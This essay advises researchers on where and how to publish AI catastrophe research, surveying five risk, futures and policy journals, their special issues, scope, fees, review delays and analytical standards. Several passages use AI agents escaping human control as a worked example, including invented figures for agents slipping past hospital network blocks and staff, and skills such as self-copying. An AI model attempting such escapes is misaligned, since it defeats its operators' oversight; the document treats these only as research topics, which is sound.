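# Publishing AI catastrophe research in risk analysis, futures and global policy journals

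## Five journals and how existential-risk researchers came to use them

AI catastrophe research is the study of how artificial intelligence could harm humanity as a whole and what people could do to prevent it. Much of it comes from computer scientists, who present it at machine-learning conferences or post it online. A smaller part appears in general journals on risk, the future or world politics. Since the 2000s, researchers who study threats to human survival have written for five of these: *Risk Analysis*, *Futures*, *Foresight*, *Global Policy* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Their early papers were mostly about other dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids and runaway warming. Later papers included AI as one danger among several.

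### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does severe harm worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. "Existential risk" is the older term, introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. "Global catastrophic risk" came into common use through a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Existential risks are the extreme end of global catastrophic risks. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that existential risks differ from the rest because they cut off the possibility of recovery.

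The lower boundary is much less settled. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, give a common definition as the death of "a significant fraction of all humans" or a comparable loss of well-being. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, uses a threshold of about 10 million deaths, or roughly one person in 800, in its bibliography of the field. A disaster could easily meet CSER's threshold without meeting the other definition, so readers can't tell how large a disaster a paper means if it uses the term without a number.

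In an AI takeover catastrophe, AI systems take control of the world from humans and use it with catastrophic results. The catastrophe would be existential if humanity died out or never regained control. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States lists among its publications a *Risk Analysis* paper by its director, Seth Baum, on takeover catastrophe from large language models.

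Most of the five journals draw on two academic fields, risk science and futures studies. Risk science is the study of how to assess, describe, communicate and manage risk in areas such as health, engineering and the environment. Futures studies, or foresight, is the study of possible, probable and desirable futures and of how people anticipate them. Risk scientists usually want to know how likely an event is and how bad it would be, while futurists may be content with a scenario, which describes a course of events that could happen without predicting that it will.

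### The journals

*Risk Analysis* began in 1981. Wiley publishes it for the Society for Risk Analysis, and its readers include toxicologists, engineers, decision analysts and the staff of regulatory agencies. The journal published work on human extinction fairly early. Baum's *Bibliography* (2011) listed 115 works on global catastrophe, among them Adrian Kent's critique in *Risk Analysis* of risk assessments for global catastrophes and Jason Matheny's 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction. A 2010 article by Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described a bias in the historical record, which understates the worst events because people can only look back on a past that left survivors. Baum reviewed the Bostrom and Ćirković book for the journal in *Global Catastrophic Risks edited by Nick Bostrom & Milan Ćirković* (2009).

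Elsevier's journal *Futures* dates from 1968, when futures studies was becoming an organised field. Slaughter (2007), in *Why is the future still a "missing dimension"?*, dates several futures journals and the field's two main associations to about four decades earlier. Futurists, planners and social scientists read *Futures*. Bruce Tonn, a policy researcher who would co-edit two special issues on catastrophe, had been writing there about the distant future since 1999.

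*Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, also an Elsevier journal, followed in 1969. It serves scholars of innovation and technology management as well as professional technology forecasters, so it is an obvious place for surveys of when experts expect human-level AI. *Foresight*, which Emerald now publishes, began in 1999 and serves much the same readers as *Futures*, plus strategists in companies and governments.

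*Global Policy*, which Wiley launched in 2010, is somewhat removed from both risk science and futures studies. Its readers are scholars of international relations, law and economics, and officials who work on cross-border problems. It published Bostrom's article on existential risk prevention as a global priority in 2013.

### Four special issues

Much of the work in *Futures* and *Foresight* appeared in special issues. These are issues on one theme, which guest editors usually assemble through a call for papers or a workshop.

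Tonn and Donald MacGregor edited the first of the four, "Human extinction", for *Futures* in 2009. They solicited at least one of the papers. In *Looking Ahead*, Seidel (2019) recalls being asked in 2006 to write an extinction scenario for the journal, having never thought about the possibility before. The essay came out three years later.

Scenarios of this kind fill much of the issue. Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, described extinction in three steps: a rapid fall in population, a regression of civilisation and technology, then environmental changes for which the survivors were unprepared. In their scenario, the last human dies of asphyxiation by 3000. Carpenter and Bishop (2009), in *The seventh mass extinction*, put extinction at about 2080, after global warming, engineered organisms and finally an impact from space. Morgan (2009), in *World on fire*, combined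 nuclear war with climate change, and Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, used accelerating warming alone. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, allowed 150 years for extinction and ruled out any "radical rupture" or anything unknown at the time, at least in theory.

The remaining papers were less narrative. *Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes and colleagues, 2009) dealt with how to write such scenarios, and *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth* (Coates, 2009) proposed a scale of devastation based on deaths. *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) looked for precedents. *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reported a web survey on who expects humans to die out.

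AI hardly figures in any of this. The editorial, Tonn and MacGregor's *Are we doomed?* (2009), introduced papers on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions. Baum lists eleven articles after the editorial, none with AI in its title, but the list skips pages 738 to 745, which could hold a twelfth.

Baum and Tonn edited the second *Futures* issue, in 2015, this time with an open call for papers. In *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) say they invited all disciplines and selected papers on merit, without trying to balance topics or authors. They wanted practical measures because, in their view, most earlier work had dealt with the moral importance of catastrophes and the difficulty of estimating their probabilities. GCRI's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* page lists ten articles after the introduction, two of them about AI.

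Ćirković wrote one of these, arguing that running a simulation of humanity would take a more advanced AI than causing a catastrophe would. Avoiding an AI catastrophe may require a world government able to steer all AI development, and such a government could also steer AI away from simulating humanity. That makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. Ćirković concluded that if we probably don't, we have more reason to spend resources on preventing asteroid impacts and nuclear war. In the other AI piece, a book review, Miles Brundage broadly supported Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but found little in it on which technologies to speed up or slow down. A third article on computing, by Andy Majot and Roman Yampolskiy, is about quantum computers that could break encryption.

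Although the call was open, much of the issue came from a small circle. Baum wrote or co-wrote three of the ten articles, and David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra each wrote or co-wrote two. Together, the three contributed to half the issue.

The 2018 *Futures* issue grew out of CSER's 2016 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. Adrian Currie, a philosopher then at CSER, edited the issue and wrote the introduction with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of CSER. It contains fifteen papers, including the editorial, and according to CSER many were first presented at the conference. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for most of the issue and the conference, and the Future of Life Institute gave a supplementary grant for the conference.

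None of the fourteen research papers is mainly about AI catastrophe. The closest is a study of foresight work in the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme. It called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the problems of specialised systems. The gap was probably partly deliberate. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to broaden the field, and observed that existing research typically dealt with discrete "knock-out" events, in which they included artificial superintelligence. Several of their contributors wrote instead about slow collapse, ecosystems, law and risk communication.

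A year later Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, and Catherine Rhodes of CSER edited Foresight's *Existential risk to humanity* issue. Its ten papers came from a guest researcher programme in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2017, which held daily seminars for two months with Sandberg as scientific leader. In their *Guest editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) single out three papers as specifically about AI. Yampolskiy drew lessons from past AI failures, Häggström examined how one might predict the goals of a superintelligent machine, and Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argued against a very rapid takeover. AI also comes up in Phil Torres's survey of the main dangers of the century, James Miller's paper on how two existential risks can be better than one, and Sandberg's paper on the effects of ever faster computation.

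This issue also drew on a small group of researchers. CSER lists fourteen authors for the paper on the long-term trajectories of civilisation, and seven of them wrote another paper in the issue.

### Why a field without a journal went there

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. GCRI followed in 2011 and CSER in 2012. Jehn and colleagues place many of the most prolific authors at these three institutes and at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies food supply after a catastrophe. The first three institutes also had links to the special issues. Baum of GCRI co-edited the 2015 issue, CSER staff helped edit the next two, and Sandberg, who led the Gothenburg programme, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

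These researchers had no journal of their own. Baum complained in 2011 that the literature was scattered over "often-disconnected places", and as late as 2019 Häggström and Rhodes wrote that the study of existential risk was not yet an established discipline. Researchers needed editors who took the subject seriously, and futures journals had them. Baum and Tonn called futures studies "especially active" on catastrophe and pointed to earlier collections, such as a 2003 issue of *World Futures* on "survival research", edited by Seidel. *Risk Analysis* presumably appealed for a different reason. Its readers already worked on events with low probabilities and very large consequences, so researchers could present extinction as the most extreme case.

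Jehn and colleagues still find no journal clearly focused on the field. They consider *Futures* the closest, but object to its broad scope, its closed access and the poor reputation of its publisher, Elsevier, among many scientists. They would like a journal that is free to both authors and readers. They also concede that the field may be too small for one, or may do better to publish in other fields' journals and build connections there. I think this concession matters more than their complaint, because publishing in other fields' journals is one of the few occasions when these researchers have to persuade people outside their own field.

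### How much of the AI work is in them

Five of the roughly 45 research papers and reviews in the four special issues, or about one in nine, are mainly about AI. Jehn and colleagues put the share in the wider literature higher, at around a quarter of publications in a typical year.

Their figure comes from the first systematic count of the field. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts, and found 3,437 documents with at least one of them. They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less the more documents in the set cite it, so that a few famous works don't link nearly all the documents together. If 400 documents cite Bostrom's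 2002 article, sharing that citation adds only 1/400 to the link between two of them, whereas a reference that only those two share adds 1/2.

A clustering program sorted the connected documents into groups. The team read titles and abstracts and threw out the groups on other subjects, such as those in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including one on AI, one on climate change and one called Foundations, which contains the texts that define and defend the field. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a dip in 2020 that the team tentatively attributes to the pandemic. These counts still include some false positives.

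For anyone choosing a journal, the most interesting result from Jehn and colleagues is that some journals appear only in particular clusters. They find *Futures* only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society*, a Springer journal on the social side of computing, only in the AI cluster and a smaller one on reasoning and risk. Both journals seem to serve the whole field when the clusters are combined.

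This finding cannot be literally true. The same review discusses an article by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza on ecosystem collapse under climate change, which appeared in the 2018 *Futures* issue. It also places a 2015 paper by Ćirković, apparently the one on simulations from *Futures*, in the AI cluster. The finding more likely describes the journals that appear most often in each cluster. That reading is believable and fits the small number of AI papers in the special issues.

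*Futures* may still have more than a little on AI, because the clusters are based on what authors cite and reflect subject matter only indirectly. An AI paper that opens with Bostrom's definition and goes on to the ethics of extinction may share more references with the Foundations texts than with articles on machine learning, and the program would then group it with the Foundations texts. The two clusters also overlap heavily in their references, because many of the field's early scholars had a particular interest in AI. I think the five journals hold a modest share of the academic work on AI catastrophe, tilted towards general and conceptual papers, and that *AI & Society* is the larger single venue.

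A search on two phrases misses papers that discuss takeover or superintelligence without using either phrase, and it can miss papers that use them only in the body if OpenAlex has no full text. Jehn and colleagues cite their own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which uses neither phrase. About half of the documents they found shared too few references with the rest to be clustered, so they checked those by hand.

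The growth figures need some caution for the same reason. "Global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before 2008, so part of the rise after 2010 may reflect wider use of the term rather than more research. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because CSER's bibliography, which does not require either exact phrase, shows a similar trend.

The largest omission is research published outside journals. Much technical research on advanced AI appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues that found only a small fraction of such research in traditional academic outlets. The July 2024 search was also too early to include the *Risk Analysis* special issue on AI risk, published in 2025 and 2026.

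## Choosing a journal and a way in

Few papers in the four special issues were mainly about AI, so an author can't count on an editor who already knows the subject. The paper has to suit the journal in some other way, usually through the kind of claim it makes. A claim that one safeguard works better than another belongs in a different journal from a claim about when a technology will arrive, even if both papers introduce AI catastrophe in the same way.

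An author should first decide what the paper claims and compare that claim with what each journal covers. The next step is to choose an article type, which determines the paper's length and how much evidence it needs. The choice between a special issue and an ordinary submission should come last, because authors who start from an open call risk changing their claim to suit it.

### What each journal covers

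*Risk Analysis* has the narrowest scope of the five. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *What makes a good Risk Analysis article?*, the journal has traditionally concentrated on public health, safety and environmental risk. Its editors especially want real applications in which analysis demonstrably improves how people manage these risks, and they usually send single-discipline work, such as pure reliability engineering, elsewhere. AI takeover fits awkwardly because nobody has yet managed that risk, let alone shown an improvement. But the Society also encourages policy papers on global risks, including cybercrime and cyberphysical hazards, which arise where software controls machinery. A policy paper of this kind is probably the easiest way in for work on AI agents. The Society also lists Ćirković, co-editor of the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, on the journal's editorial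 board.

Research articles in *Risk Analysis* can be up to 7,000 words long. Perspectives, which argue a point of view, can be about 3,500 words, which is enough for one argument but hardly enough to present a model and justify each of its estimates. Review is double-blind, so authors and referees do not learn each other's names. Authors must disclose any use of AI. They can also use an experimental AI screening tool to check whether a draft suits the journal.

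*Futures* covers subjects from cultures and economies to the planet and humanity, but above all it seeks to analyse and challenge "uses, misuses and abuses of futures", according to a statement reproduced in the directory of journals that Cirad, the French agricultural research centre, keeps for authors. A "future" in this sense is a picture of what is to come that people act on today. Planners use one when they test a budget against several scenarios, and misuse it when they take a scenario for a forecast. A company that calls its product inevitable to prevent regulation is arguably abusing one.

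A paper that only estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe would not address this interest, however good the estimate. In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (2026), Derbyshire, Beard and three colleagues, all members of the journal's editorial team, raise the related worry that a mathematical model can change the future it describes. Beard also works at CSER. In the coronavirus pandemic, scenarios of rapid spread helped to justify strict quarantines, which kept those scenarios from coming true. An author who sends *Futures* a model of AI risk should expect to discuss what people might do with the results.

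Emerald's *Foresight* page describes a more practical journal, for people who study trends, explore alternative futures, set priorities and devise strategies. It accepts conceptual papers, which cover philosophical discussion, and viewpoints, which rest on the author's opinion, so an author without data does not need to present an argument as a study. Articles must be 5,000 to 7,000 words, including the abstract, references, tables and appendices, and each figure or table counts as 280 words. A paper with five figures and 1,500 words of references therefore has at most 4,100 words left for everything else. Emerald lets authors use a language model to polish their English, but not to write any part of the article, including the abstract and the literature review.

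*Technological Forecasting and Social Change* covers three areas, according to Cirad's entry on the journal: forecasting the emergence and impact of technologies, managers' decisions about innovation, and the effects of innovation on society, organisations and the environment. A forecast of human-level AI clearly fits. But the editors treat forecasting as a planning tool and want a contribution to practice as well as theory, so the author should be able to name someone who would plan differently because of the result.

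*Global Policy* covers risks that cross borders and collective action problems, in which each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. Its *Contribute* page offers the widest choice of lengths. Research articles can be 8,000 words, policy analyses 5,000 to 7,000, and practitioner commentaries by policy makers 1,500. Anyone who disagrees with an article in the journal can also write a 1,000-word response, a way in that takes little work. In the *Call for Papers* for its early-career series, the journal asks authors what policy insights their piece provides, so a paper that has none probably belongs elsewhere.

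Open-access fees are the charges for making an article free to read. The oldest of the five prices are Cirad's for *Risk Analysis* and *Global Policy*, which date from January 2022. Cirad also lists a price for *Foresight*. Authors should confirm all five before they budget. A dash in the table marks a figure to look up in the journal's current guide for authors.

| Journal | Stated scope | Article types | Word limits | Review | Optional open-access fee | Published decision time |
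|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk Analysis* | Health, safety and environmental risk; some global and cyber risks | Research articles, Perspectives, book reviews, occasional profiles and topical essays | Research 7,000; Perspectives about 3,500 | Double-blind | €3,550 (January 2022) | — |
| *Futures* | Medium- and long-term futures, and how people use and misuse them | Research articles, reviews, short articles | — | Peer review | $2,450 (February 2023) | — |
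| *Foresight* | Trends, alternative futures, priorities and strategy | Research, conceptual and technical papers, viewpoints, case studies, reviews | 5,000–7,000, everything included | Double-blind, at least two referees | €2,880 | 102 days to first decision (2023–24) |
| *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* | Technology forecasting, innovation management, effects of innovation | Research, short and technical articles | — | Peer review | $3,490 (February 2025) | — |
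| *Global Policy* | Global risks, collective action problems, policy responses | Research articles, policy analyses, practitioner commentaries, responses, review essays | Research 8,000; policy analysis 5,000–7,000; commentary 1,500; response 1,000 | Peer review | €3,100 (January 2022) | — |

None of the five journals requires authors to pay. If they don't pay, the article is available only to subscribers, but they can usually post the accepted manuscript, which is the text after peer review and before typesetting. Emerald allows this as soon as the article appears. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* has a 24-month embargo, according to Cirad, and that is a long time for a forecast about AI to be available only to subscribers.

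### One question, five papers

Suppose an author wants to know whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, could escape human control. An agent escapes, as the term is used here, when it runs on computers where its operators can't stop it. The question as it stands is too broad for any of the five journals.

For *Risk Analysis*, the author could ask which safeguard a hospital should buy first. Suppose AI agents try a forbidden connection in one task out of 1,000, the hospital's network blocks 95% of the attempts, and staff miss half of the rest. With 400,000 tasks a year, agents would make 400 attempts, of which 20 would get past the network and 10 would also get past staff. Training that halves the share staff miss would reduce those 10 escapes to 5, and better software that blocks 99% of attempts would reduce them to 2. If the two cost about the same, the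 hospital should buy the software. These numbers are invented, and a real paper would need test results and incident records, with expert estimates to fill the gaps. Its conclusion would be about which safeguard to buy, though it might end with a paragraph on human extinction.

A paper for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* would make a claim about when an AI could escape human control. The author could track test results over several years for the skills an AI would need to escape, such as copying itself to another machine or paying for servers, or could survey specialists. The paper would then give a range of years in which escape might become possible, along with the time companies need to put controls in place. If the controls take three years to install and the range starts two years from now, companies have a reason to begin before the forecast becomes more precise.

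In the *Global Policy* version, the problem is that an escaped agent might copy itself to servers in several countries, and then no single government could shut it down. Each government would also have some reason to leave the expensive monitoring to the others. For evidence, the paper would examine existing agreements on cybercrime or incident reporting and show where they fall short. It should end with a proposal specific enough for readers to reject, such as a contact point for escaped agents, with a named body to run it and a rule on who may order a shutdown.

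For *Foresight*, the author could ask how an organisation should prepare for an AI catastrophe without estimating its probability. Operators at a workshop might build scenarios from trends such as cheaper computing and less supervision, then pick early signs of each scenario. The author would then argue that certain signs deserve attention and conclude with an action for each. An author without a workshop could submit the scenarios as a conceptual paper.

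*Futures* calls for the largest change, because the paper would have to study how people use the idea of escape, with speeches, company documents and interviews as evidence. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a speech to the European Parliament that echoed a warning of extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. A *Futures* paper could trace how that warning spread, who gained from it and which other futures dropped out of the debate. It could reach a conclusion without deciding whether agents will escape. Bareis and colleagues published their review of the tacit assumptions behind such warnings in *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal, but the topic would also have suited *Futures*.

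These are five different papers, each with its own evidence. Emerald and the Society for Risk Analysis both forbid sending one manuscript to several journals at once. After a rejection, an author will usually have to change the conclusion as well as the introduction.

### Special issue or ordinary submission

The editor of a special issue has already announced an interest in its subject. That matters at a journal like *Foresight*, where the editor can decline a paper before peer review and where, by Emerald's figures, 18% of submissions in the year to May 2024 were accepted. Readers who come for one paper may also find others on the same theme. In the 2019 special issue of *Foresight*, Torres's survey of the century's dangers appeared next to Karin Kuhlemann's paper on why some catastrophic risks attract less attention than others. Appearing in the special issue did not count against papers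 at the journal, since the one on long-term trajectories of civilisation won an outstanding-paper award in 2020.

Guest editors may also help with the writing. IIASA, an international systems-analysis institute in Austria, invites drafts by 3 January 2027 for its *Special issue in Futures and July iEMSs workshop* and offers help to people who have an idea for a manuscript. The theme is frameworks for sustainability scenarios, so a paper on escaping AI agents would have to change almost completely. A deadline can help an author who would otherwise keep revising, but guest editors sometimes move it. The Society for Risk Analysis' call for *Integration of risk warning and emergency response to extreme disasters* gave an "extended deadline" of 31 July 2024, with reviews due to finish in December and the issue planned for early 2025.

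Calls for papers that mention AI need careful reading, because they may exclude work on AI catastrophe. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bridging the Gap Between Artificial Intelligence and Risk Analysis* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, was about human–AI teaming, meaning people and AI systems assessing risks together. The guest editors, Mario Brito and Tony Cox, ruled out papers solely on the risks of AI systems unless they directly analysed what those risks mean for such teams. The hospital paper above would therefore have been out of scope. It could have qualified if the author had studied analysts who rely on an AI system to search logs for escape attempts, and measured how often the analysts overrule it and how often they are right to do so.

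That would be a good paper, but it addresses a different question. In July 2026, the Society's news column described a closer match, a forthcoming *Risk Analysis* study of "agentic loafing", in which clinicians stop using AI as a tool and simply approve its judgements. Health risk and human–AI teaming are both central to the study. An author unsure whether a paper fits a themed call can delete the paragraphs that tie it to the theme. If the conclusion doesn't change, the paper probably belongs in an ordinary issue.

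With ordinary submission, the author also doesn't have to wait for a special issue on the right theme. Anyone who just missed the 2009 *Futures* issue on extinction had to wait six years for the next. Review is also more independent. Special issues on existential risk have drawn heavily on a small circle of authors and on conference talks, and referees who heard a talk will recognise the paper even if it is anonymised. A sceptical reader may reasonably give more credit to a paper that convinced an editor with no prior stake in the subject.

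Ordinary submission seems the better default for most AI papers. A special issue is worth choosing when its call for papers already describes the paper's finding. The author then loses little time, at least at *Risk Analysis*, which said in its 2026 call that it would put accepted papers online promptly, although the issue will not be final until summer 2027.

### Delay and preprints

*Foresight* is the only journal in the table with a published decision time. It aims for a first decision within 60 days, but the actual time for submissions between June 2023 and May 2024 was 102 days. That figure runs until the editors consider the referees' reports, so it is a poor guide to papers they decline at once. Two rejections in a row at that pace would take nearly seven months. The guest editors of the 2026 *Risk Analysis* issue planned a similar schedule, with first reviews three months after the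 deadline.

Elsewhere an author can work out the delay from the dates printed on published papers. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes how they built CSER's bibliography of the field. *Futures* received the paper on 1 February 2019, accepted it 325 days later, on 23 December, and published it online three days after that. The revised version arrived only a week before acceptance. The dates don't show how much of the time the referees took and how much the 24 authors needed to agree on a revision.

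The article by Derbyshire and colleagues went through the same journal in 64 days. *Futures* received it on 17 January 2026, had the revision by 2 March and accepted it on 22 March. Few authors should plan on that speed, because these writers belong to the journal's editorial team and meant the article as guidance for people who submit there. Its fit with the journal was clear from the start, and they knew what its editors wanted when they revised it.

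The wait for Bareis and colleagues' AI paper fell between those two. *AI and Ethics* received it on 20 August 2025 and accepted it after 97 days, and the published version is dated 28 January 2026, 64 days after acceptance. The Journal of Futures Studies, a small free journal that relies on volunteer referees, tells authors to expect 12 to 24 months from submission to a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article. Three papers can't establish a normal delay for any journal. Printed dates also make the process look better than it is, because they leave out papers that were never accepted and any months an accepted paper spent at journals that rejected it.

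A delay of this length is a problem for AI research, because a tested system may be obsolete by the time the paper appears. Many authors therefore post a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed. If Shackelford and colleagues had posted one on the day they submitted, readers could have read the paper 328 days earlier. Emerald normally bars work that has already appeared in similar form, but makes an exception under its preprint policy. Authors should check the other journals' preprint rules before posting.

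Posting a preprint makes it harder to stay anonymous during review. Emerald tells authors to write "previous research has demonstrated" instead of "our previous research", to keep acknowledgements in a separate file, and to check that links to data don't reveal who they are. None of this helps if a referee searches for the title and finds the preprint with the names on it. The risk is greater in a small field, where referees may follow the same authors online. Using a different title for the journal version and not mentioning the preprint on social media until the decision make accidental discovery less likely, but a referee who wants to know who wrote the paper will still find out.

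Authors can instead wait and post the accepted manuscript. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh posted a "Penultimate Version" of their introduction to the 2018 issue before *Futures* published it. This keeps the review blind and gives readers a free copy, but most of the delay has passed by then. Shackelford and colleagues would have reached readers only three days before publication. For a paper that tests current AI systems, an early preprint is usually worth the lost anonymity. A little-known author with a conceptual argument has more to gain from anonymous review, and the argument will probably still be relevant in a year.

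## What editors and referees look for

Whether *Risk Analysis* publishes a paper depends mostly on the area editor who handles it. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Editorial Staff* page lists nine area editors under the editor-in-chief, Tony Cox. Each takes manuscripts in roughly one field and decides whether to publish them, using the referees' reports as advice. An author who receives two conflicting reports should therefore work out which objections the editor shares.

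None of the nine areas is about AI catastrophe. A model of the probability of takeover would probably go to mathematical modelling and machine learning, which Roshanak Nateghi of Purdue University edits. A comparison of safeguards fits decision and management science, and a paper on regulation fits policy, which Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger edits. A survey of public fears could go to risk perception, a study of warnings to risk communication, and a study of technical controls to engineering. Of the other three areas, natural hazards, microbial risk and health, only health seems suitable, for something like the hospital paper above. The choice of area affects which referees the editor is likely to invite. A modeller will check the arithmetic first, and a decision scientist will want to know what the options are.

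For modelling papers, the Society for Risk Analysis also refers authors to two pages of guidance that Seth Guikema and Laura McLay published in the journal in 2014. Guikema was then the area editor for modelling and now handles papers on natural hazards.

### The risk-science standard

Aven has also done much to set out what risk scientists expect of an analysis. He led the eleven-person group, including Cox and Guikema, that produced the Society's principles for the field, Aven, Andersen and colleagues' *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles* (2018). He was also one of 17 contributors to a set of quality tests, Lathrop, Roed and colleagues' *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (2019). Both documents cover risk analysis in general rather than journal papers, but three of the journal's editors helped write the principles, so an author can expect similar ideas in their decision letters.

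In *Out of sight but still in mind*, Derbyshire and Aven (2024) define risk as the pair (C, U), where C is the consequences of an activity and U is the uncertainty about them. Nobody knows C in advance, so an assessor describes the risk with three components, (C′, Q, K). C′ is the set of consequences the assessor has specified, such as a number of deaths, and surprises come from differences between C′ and C. Q is a measure of uncertainty, often a probability, and K is the knowledge that C′ and Q are based on.

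"AI takeover" alone is too vague to serve as C′. An author could specify that AI systems control most of the world's electricity and weapons, that no government can take control back within a year, and that at least 10 million people die as a result. Other authors might choose different thresholds, but a referee can at least tell which outcome the probability refers to.

Q needs the same care. Aven's group distinguishes two meanings of probability. A frequentist probability is the share of times an event would happen if the same situation were repeated forever. This works for faulty valves but hardly for AI takeover. The other meaning is a degree of belief, which the group explains with an urn. Someone who gives takeover a 5% probability is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn where 5 of the 100 balls are red. The group writes this probability as P(A|K), where A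 is the event and K is what the person knows. Because the probability depends on K, two assessors can arrive at 5% and 0.5% without either miscalculating.

An assessor who finds a single probability too precise can give an interval. An interval of 1% to 20% means the assessor judges the event at least as likely as drawing one particular ball at random from 100, and no more likely than drawing one from five, but won't be more precise than that. A confidence interval is different because it is calculated from sample data, so an author who plots a probability interval as an error bar has to explain what the bar represents.

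The strength of the knowledge behind a probability matters because the number alone doesn't show it. A 5% failure rate from 10,000 valve tests and a 5% chance of takeover from a dozen opinions have the same Q but very different K. Derbyshire and Aven warn against dismissing a severe event for its low probability when little knowledge supports the number. Weak knowledge also counts against authors who treat a 5% estimate as established and build a policy on it.

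Derbyshire and Aven also think that a heading for knowledge may draw attention away from what the assessors don't know. They extend the description to (C′, Q, K, UK, T), where UK is "unknowledge", the relevant knowledge that the assessors lack, and T is the change in all of this over time. AI is one of their examples, since each milestone may raise more questions than it answers. Some unknowledge is unknown to everyone, but some is easy to reduce because somebody already has the answer. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American agencies knew of plans to hijack aircraft, but nobody combined the information. In AI, the equivalent might be a company's unpublished test results, which an author could ask for.

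UK is difficult because it has no natural limit. Derbyshire and Aven accept that it can rarely be calculated, and a referee can always think of something else the author failed to consider. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) proposes scenarios as a disciplined way to look for such gaps. Derbyshire (2026) adds a useful limit in *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, arguing that a newly imagined possibility must connect to present knowledge to be credible. An AI that persuades staff to copy its files meets that condition better than one that exploits undiscovered physics.

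An analysis can do all this and still be of no use to anyone. Lathrop and colleagues therefore begin their tests with the goal of the analysis, the decision it supports and the decision-maker's alternatives. They based the tests on failures they had seen in practice. Analysts answer each test with yes, no or not applicable, and explain what every "no" means for the decision. Lathrop and colleagues expect no real analysis to pass every test, but they want analysts to disclose all the shortfalls. A paper with poor data can still meet the standard if it acknowledges the problem and explains how it affects the paper's advice.

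The tests separate six sources of uncertainty: natural variation, limited data, expert judgement, disagreement among experts, the choice of scenarios and the model itself. Nearly all of them are a problem for a paper on AI takeover. Expert judgement counts as uncertain even when the experts agree.

One of their cases shows why scoring dangers from 1 to 5 can mislead. A major model multiplied pairs of scores that only ranked probabilities, then added up the products. When analysts changed the scores but kept their order, the final ranking changed. Suppose one route to AI takeover scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another scores 3 for each. The products are 10 and 9, so the first route looks worse. If the five levels were scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 instead, the products would be 12 and 16, and the second would look worse.

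The Society for Risk Analysis (2021) launched the tests as the Risk Analysis Quality Test, which by then had 19 authors. Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues, in *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality* (2024), count 76 questions in it. They applied the test to reporting in a large project, to descriptions of risk and to an organisation's culture, and found that it can improve quality at all three levels. All four researchers had helped write the test, so this is evidence that it works when its developers use it. It doesn't show whether papers that do well on the test are more likely to pass peer review.

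### The futures standard

At *Futures*, the clearest guide is the March 2026 article by Derbyshire and colleagues, a group of five that includes the journal's editor. They also meant it to inform editorial decisions. Their main concern is models that turn large amounts of data into probabilities for possible futures. An AI takeover estimate from twelve experts is a borderline case because it contains little data, but an editor would probably have the same worries about it.

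Their first concern is that models can miss surprises, because people build them from what they already know. Many models also assume that the world is stable in two ways. Stationarity means that a series of measurements keeps the same average and spread over time, so estimates from any 50 years of a 200-year record would be much the same. Ergodicity means that a system eventually passes through all its possible states, so nothing in its past rules out a future state. Neither assumption suits AI very well, because a new training method can break a trend in test results, and a treaty or a war could rule out futures that were possible before.

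The second concern, which they call "counter-performativity", is that a model can change the future it describes, as in the pandemic scenarios above. In their climate example, scientists who narrowed the estimated range of global warming may have made its upper limit look safer than it is, and so discouraged action. The effect can also be deliberate. Derbyshire and colleagues accuse Britain's gas-boiler lobby of using models to slow the spread of heat pumps. An AI forecast could lead one government to regulate the technology but convince another that it had to build it first.

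The third concern is the dominance of models in policy. The British Treasury's handbooks favour randomised trials and cost-benefit analysis, which deal poorly with irreversible ruin, and people whose knowledge isn't numerical lose influence. Derbyshire and colleagues would still like more models in the journal, combined with other methods.

Six principles follow from these concerns, including transparency and reflexivity. Transparency means that a non-expert can understand the paper and that authors state every assumption, including those about stability. Authors should also describe when the model would mislead. Reflexivity means considering how the model frames reality, how people may react to it and whose idea of a desirable future it contains.

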